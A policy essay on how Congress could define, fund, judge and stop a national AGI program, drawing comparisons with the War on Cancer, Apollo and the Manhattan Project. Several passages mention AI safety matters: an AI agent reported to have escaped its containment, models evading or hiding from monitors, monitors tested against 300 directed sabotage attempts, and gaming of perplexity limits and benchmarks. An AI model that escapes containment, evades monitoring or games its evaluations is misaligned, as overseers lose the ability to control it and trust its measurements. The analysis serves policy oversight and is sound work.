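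Casar now wants a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. That term might be easier to define, but the September bill uses it only once and does not define it. Vague wording helped the National Cancer Act pass, but with prison sentences at stake, legislators would have to agree on much more.

### Whether AGI should be a research goal at all

Some researchers think AGI has problems as a goal beyond its missing definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul, Hancox-Li and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that the goal creates for the field. The first is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Senators and scientists did this in 1971 when they all supported the "conquest" of cancer, and Brockman and the Commission could do it now.

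A second trap is that pursuing AGI makes bad science worse. AI research already has weak measurements and often confuses exploring an idea with testing it, and a goal that nobody can define makes claims harder to disprove. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to treating the goal as value-neutral. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence is partly a judgment about what matters, as when Hendrycks and colleagues gave memory the same weight as mathematics.

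Another trap is the "goal lottery", in which a goal wins through money, fashion or luck rather than merit. A third is "generality debt", in which researchers promise a general system and put off deciding what it should do and for whom. The last is normalized exclusion, in which the field gets used to leaving most affected people and many other disciplines out of the choice of goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting more specific and more varied goals, and involving more people in choosing them.

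Of the objections to making AGI a goal, the illusion of consensus and generality debt are the most serious for a government program. A company can postpone deciding what its AI is for, and its customers will work some of it out. But Congress would be spending public money, and someone would eventually ask what the country had received for it. The charge of bad science is less convincing as an argument against AGI in particular, because poor measurement could also spoil research on a narrow goal.

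Defenders of AGI as a goal can reply that a loose aim still helps when progress on many separate tests is fast and visible. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent in six months, even with the less favorable setup, and nobody had to define AGI to see this. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's yearly competition on an older set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. Mathematicians had also proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart, and Astra helped to reduce this bound to 186.

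The reply is strong. Cancer researchers could run a clear trial of a leukemia drug even though their national program had no clear goal, and AI researchers can run far more tests. A doctor may wait years to learn whether patients live longer, while an AI company can test a new model within days. If a method fails, researchers usually find out in time to try another.

More is known about how to reach AGI than was known about how to cure cancer in 1971. Companies have methods that keep raising test scores, although they can't predict which abilities will improve or when. ARC Prize expected people to remain better than AI at learning its games in few actions, but Astra overtook them within months. A planner who relied on that forecast would have set the target too low. Strategic Computing's planners set the target for their self-driving vehicle too high.

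Fast progress on tests shows only that models are getting better at what the tests measure. Marcus expects Astra to do best in areas where answers are easy to verify, which are also the areas where tests are easiest to write. A program guided by such tests could make real progress for years while learning little about work that is hard to grade, such as running a school or negotiating a treaty.

The tests also don't provide an agreed endpoint. ARC Prize designs harder tests as models master the old ones, and is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. This is a sensible way to show researchers what to work on next, but Congress could not use it to decide when to stop funding the program.

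## Budgets, milestones and oversight for an AGI program

The Genesis Mission is an early example of how a national AI program might account for its money. According to the American Institute of Physics, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it would call on the country's brightest minds and industries, much as the Manhattan Project and Apollo had. President Trump's order gave the Energy Department a series of deadlines.

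| Days after the order | What the department had to do |
|---|---|
| 60 | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges of national importance |
| 90 | Identify the computing, storage and networking available |
| 120 | Choose the first datasets and plan how to add them securely |
| 240 | Review how well federal laboratories could run experiments directed by AI |
| 270 | "Seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge |

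Outsiders can check these dates, but the first four steps required only lists, plans and reviews. The last step, due on August 21, 2026, came closest to requiring a result, but the text in the Federal Register only required the department to try, as far as its funding allowed. Sokhansanj and Arnold explained in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (2025) that the president could not provide new money by signing an order, so the full plan depended on Congress.

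The Department of Energy has described the Genesis Mission's first year mostly in terms of inputs. By October it had chosen 297 projects, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The October awards included $159 million for second-phase projects, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). In the summary of *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), officials took credit for mobilizing the country's scientists and securing billions of dollars in partnerships.

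The arguments about money are familiar too. According to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), the mission's director, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress for more money. He has also denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In 1974, Arthur Kornberg complained that the cancer program was diverting research funds.

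A year is too short to judge a research program by its discoveries, and Genesis is meant to build a tool for other scientists. But its yearly reports to the president may not reveal much more about discoveries in later years. They must cover the platform's readiness, participation by laboratories and workers, research outputs and partnerships, according to Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission*. Of these, only research outputs relate to discoveries, and a program can publish a lot without reaching its goal. The Virus Cancer Program produced 1,183 publications in one year but no vaccine. The department could make progress easier to judge by setting an outcome target for each of its challenges, such as a battery material with a stated capacity by a stated year.

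### Overseers and the choice of test

The overseers of an AGI program would also have trouble judging it, because they could tell that a data center was late but not that AGI was. Similarly, the President's Cancer Panel could spot a stalled contract but had no standard for judging the research.

The government's main agreement with AI companies has a similar gap. In September 2026 Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor can check whether a company followed its own controls, but needs a separate standard to judge whether those controls were good enough.

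Success would depend on the choice of test, and AI tests quickly stop being useful. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent that year and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the results. If Congress had set a target of 90 percent in 2020, the program would have met it within five years, but a target of 95 percent would have been impossible to meet legitimately.

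Two measures of the same period can also support opposite conclusions, so a program director could cite one to show that AI was speeding up while a critic cited the other to show that it had stalled. Companies first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, which they call pretraining, and then reward it for good answers. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's measure of pretraining, its models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of overall ability began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024.

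### Where cancer is a poor guide

The federal government paid for much of American cancer research, but private companies already pay for most work on advanced AI. AI would probably keep improving even if a federal AGI program were badly run, which would make it hard to tell what the public money had achieved. Federal managers could take credit for progress at OpenAI or Google, much as supporters of the cancer program could take credit for lives saved because people quit smoking.

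AI researchers also have a more dependable way to turn money into progress. They can plot how a model's scores rise with the computing power used to train it, and use the curve to plan a larger model. The NCI's managers had no such curve relating spending to cures. An AI system can also be useful long before anyone agrees to call it AGI, whereas a cancer vaccine protects nobody until it is finished.

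An AGI program is therefore unlikely to spend money for decades without results. The greater danger is that there would be no reason to stop it, and work on more capable AI could continue after people had lost the ability to supervise it. That would be worse than the waste of money that could result from an endless search for cancer cures.

Leaders of two of the companies building these systems take this danger seriously. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that AI companies must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

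An AGI program would need a stopping rule as well as a completion criterion, because work can keep expanding after the original goal is met. The Manhattan Project met its goal, and a few years later the United States expanded its bomb factories far beyond their wartime size. A stopping rule is a condition under which managers must halt even if they could go further.

### Whether a crash program could work yet

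*Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 paper by Levin and Maas, argues that a crash program for AGI makes sense only once researchers have a roadmap. Levin and Maas say the United States could have spent 40 percent of its economic output on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend the money on. By 1942, scientists could divide the work into tasks, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that different teams could work on at once.

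Levin and Maas call the period after this point a "runway". They use "surface area" to mean how easily people can divide a problem and work on its parts at the same time. A problem with little surface area may need a series of insights, each building on the last, and hiring thousands of people won't make those insights come much faster.

They cite Strategic Computing as a program that started before there was a runway. They add that even if nine out of ten crash programs began too early, the tenth would make the idea worth taking seriously. This is a good reason for governments to study whether a runway exists, but not to fund crash programs before one does.

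In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the runway was probably still in the future. They proposed six signs of its arrival, and the table compares them with the situation in 2026.

| Sign of a runway | Present in 2026? |
|---|---|
| A list of smaller problems that add up to AGI | No, because people disagree about what AGI is |
| A known return on money, data and computing power | Partly |
| Progress that depends more on equipment than on rare insights | Largely |
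| Several approaches that teams can try in parallel | Yes |
| Fast feedback | Yes for work that is easy to grade, no for much other work |
| Companies and governments acting as if AGI is close | Yes |

The second sign is only partly present because companies can predict a model's pretraining score better than they can predict its abilities. When OpenAI published its pretraining scores in November, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had foreseen which abilities would appear at which score. The evidence for parallel approaches is better, since OpenAI's models kept improving through reinforcement learning in years when their pretraining scores hardly moved.

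The last sign has changed the most. In 2020, no AI lab had even a multibillion-dollar yearly budget, which Levin and Maas took as evidence against a runway. By 2025, people expected that training a single model might soon cost $100 billion. But the behavior of companies and politicians is weak evidence, because they may be following one another. In 1970, for example, both houses of Congress voted unanimously to conquer cancer by 1976, and that goal was not met.

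The most serious gap is the lack of a list of smaller problems to solve on the way to AGI. Levin and Maas wanted a goal about as clear as exploding a bomb or landing on the moon, and AGI still has no definition that clear. AI researchers have a route to more capable models, but they don't know how far along it AGI is.

A government also has less to add. Levin and Maas had in mind a program 10 to 100 times larger than any existing project. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of the country's output, which would be about $100 billion a year today. If a private project cost that much, a program ten times larger would need $1 trillion a year, or about 4 percent of output. Even if there is a runway, companies are already on it, and Congress would find it hard to outspend them by enough to matter.

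A government that wrongly concludes it can sprint to AGI could compromise safety as well as waste money. Levin and Maas warn that a government that thinks it can sprint will assume its rivals can too, and may start at once despite its doubts. It would then have a strong incentive to rush safety work.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI has set goals narrower than AGI. In October 2025 it announced that it was aiming for an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Besides these dates, OpenAI would need a way to tell when it had met the goals.

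One possible measure of progress is the share of assigned research tasks that AI agents complete unaided. A rise from 25 to 50 percent in six months would be much more informative than a declaration that AGI has arrived, but it would depend on which tasks employees chose to hand over. If employees stopped assigning the tasks that agents were bad at, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. If employees began assigning harder tasks, the rate would understate the improvement. A fixed set of tasks would avoid both problems.

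OpenAI also sets the goals and decides whether it has met them. "Intern" and "researcher" are job titles, and people can disagree about how good an intern has to be. The March 2028 date doesn't require OpenAI to stop. An automated researcher would help the company build more capable models, so meeting the goal would give it more reason to continue.

### The dispute over perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something like a stopping rule in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies would compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree on common limits based on this and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

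Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, which is often a word or part of a word. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. If the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss is −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Both fall as the model improves.

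Pachocki chose this measure because he believes most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. The proposal has support outside OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. One of her colleagues, speaking personally, thought limiting perplexity was much better than limiting computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing power.

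Altman and Brockman endorsed perplexity as the type of test to use on November 30. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's own figures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

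Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker. The usual problem with targets is that people make results look better than they are, as a hospital can with its five-year survival rate. An AI company trying to stay under a limit has the opposite incentive, to make its model look worse.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, and it has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's other concern that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train models.

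Different companies' scores are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰. If one model divides the passage into 60 tokens and the other into 40, the first has a perplexity of 2 to the power of 120/60, or 4, and the second has a perplexity of 2 to the power of 120/40, or 8. Companies could correct for this by measuring loss per letter instead of per token, but they would still need to agree on which text to use and make sure that no model had been trained on it.

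Kaplan's first objection is a reason not to rely on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed other measurements too, so they disagree less than it might seem. Kaplan also wants companies to track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about but harder to measure. For example, a model that was very good at evading monitors might also be good at hiding that ability.

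### Three goals in place of one

Congress could avoid some of these problems by splitting the phrase "acquire AGI first" into separate goals. "AGI" describes an ability, "first" describes a race, and "acquire" implies that the government would control the result. The table lists a goal for each word, and its numbers are only examples.

| Word | Test | Date | Judge | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
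| AGI | A system does at least 400 of 500 secret week-long desk jobs as well as a professional | End of 2029 | Professionals hired by NIST, who don't know whose work they are grading | Funding ends when a system passes or the date arrives |
| First | An American system passes that test before any foreign one | End of 2029 | NIST, with intelligence agencies' advice on secret systems | The race ends when anyone passes |
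| Acquire | Monitors catch all of 300 acts of sabotage that testers have told the system to attempt | Before work starts on each more capable system | Testers who answer to Congress | Work stops until the monitors pass |

The first goal leaves out physical work, projects that take longer than a week, and jobs whose results are hard to grade. A system could pass the test and still be unable to run a school. If Congress wanted more than the test required, it would have to pass a new law and explain why.

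The second goal leaves out the reason for wanting to be first. An American company could pass in March and a Chinese one in April, and the lead might be worth very little. The judges might also miss a system that another government was keeping secret. Kennedy did not have to worry about a secret moon landing, since a country that went there for prestige would want people to know.

The third goal doesn't cover kinds of sabotage that the testers fail to think of. Even for the kinds they test, a perfect score would not prove that the monitors were perfect, because monitors that missed 1 percent of attempts would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 300. The rule would apply only to the government's program, so a private company could continue while the program was paused.

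Writing the goals separately also shows that they can conflict. If the monitors failed the third test while a Chinese system was close to passing the first, Congress would have to choose between stopping and trying to win. Legislators who disagree about that choice can all support "acquire AGI first", much as people with different aims could all support the conquest of cancer. Agreeing on the table would be harder, but it would be better to have that argument before the program began.

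### Gaming, haste and the case for broader aims

Precise targets can lead people to work toward passing the test instead of reaching the goal behind it. The company that built Strategic Computing's self-driving vehicle met its milestones with shortcuts that did little to help the vehicle cross open country. An AI company might likewise train its models on projects very similar to those in the test. Keeping the test projects secret would help, but the law would also need to limit the number of attempts. A system that could complete 77 percent of such projects on average would have about a 6 percent chance of completing 400 out of 500 by luck. With ten tries, each on new projects, its chance of passing at least once would be nearly half.

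A date can also make people rush, which is more dangerous with AI than with a vehicle on a test track. One remedy is to have the program's funding end on that date, rather than require success by then, so that Congress has to review the program whatever it has achieved. Managers might still hurry to have something to show, which is a good reason to give the third goal a separate judge who gains nothing when the program meets the first two.

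A company that pauses AI development loses ground to competitors that continue. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, and said it had done so "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a company can stop for a while, but it is also why OpenAI wants its competitors to accept the same limits.

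In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare, 2025), Chessen and Martell object to treating AGI as a single prize. They expect AI to be useful in many fields, so they think a country will gain more from applying it well than from inventing it first. They also fear that a secret military program would alarm the public and provoke China. They recommend a public program with specific civilian uses, such as personalized education and health care, along with research on safety and on alternatives to today's main AI methods.

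Chessen and Martell propose one national program with seven aims, including spreading AI through the whole economy, producing more energy and pursuing diplomacy with China. They argue that narrow initiatives alone would not spread AI that widely. They take Apollo as their model because it was open and involved much of society. But Apollo could be completed because it had one narrow goal, and the scholarships and inventions they admire were by-products.

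Chessen and Martell's plan would still be easier to judge than a race to AGI if each use had its own target. A tutoring program could promise to raise reading scores by a stated amount in a stated number of schools, and Congress could end it if the scores didn't rise. Chessen and Martell call for "measurably effective" applications but give no such figures, and without them the plan's seven goals would be vague, as the goal of AGI is.
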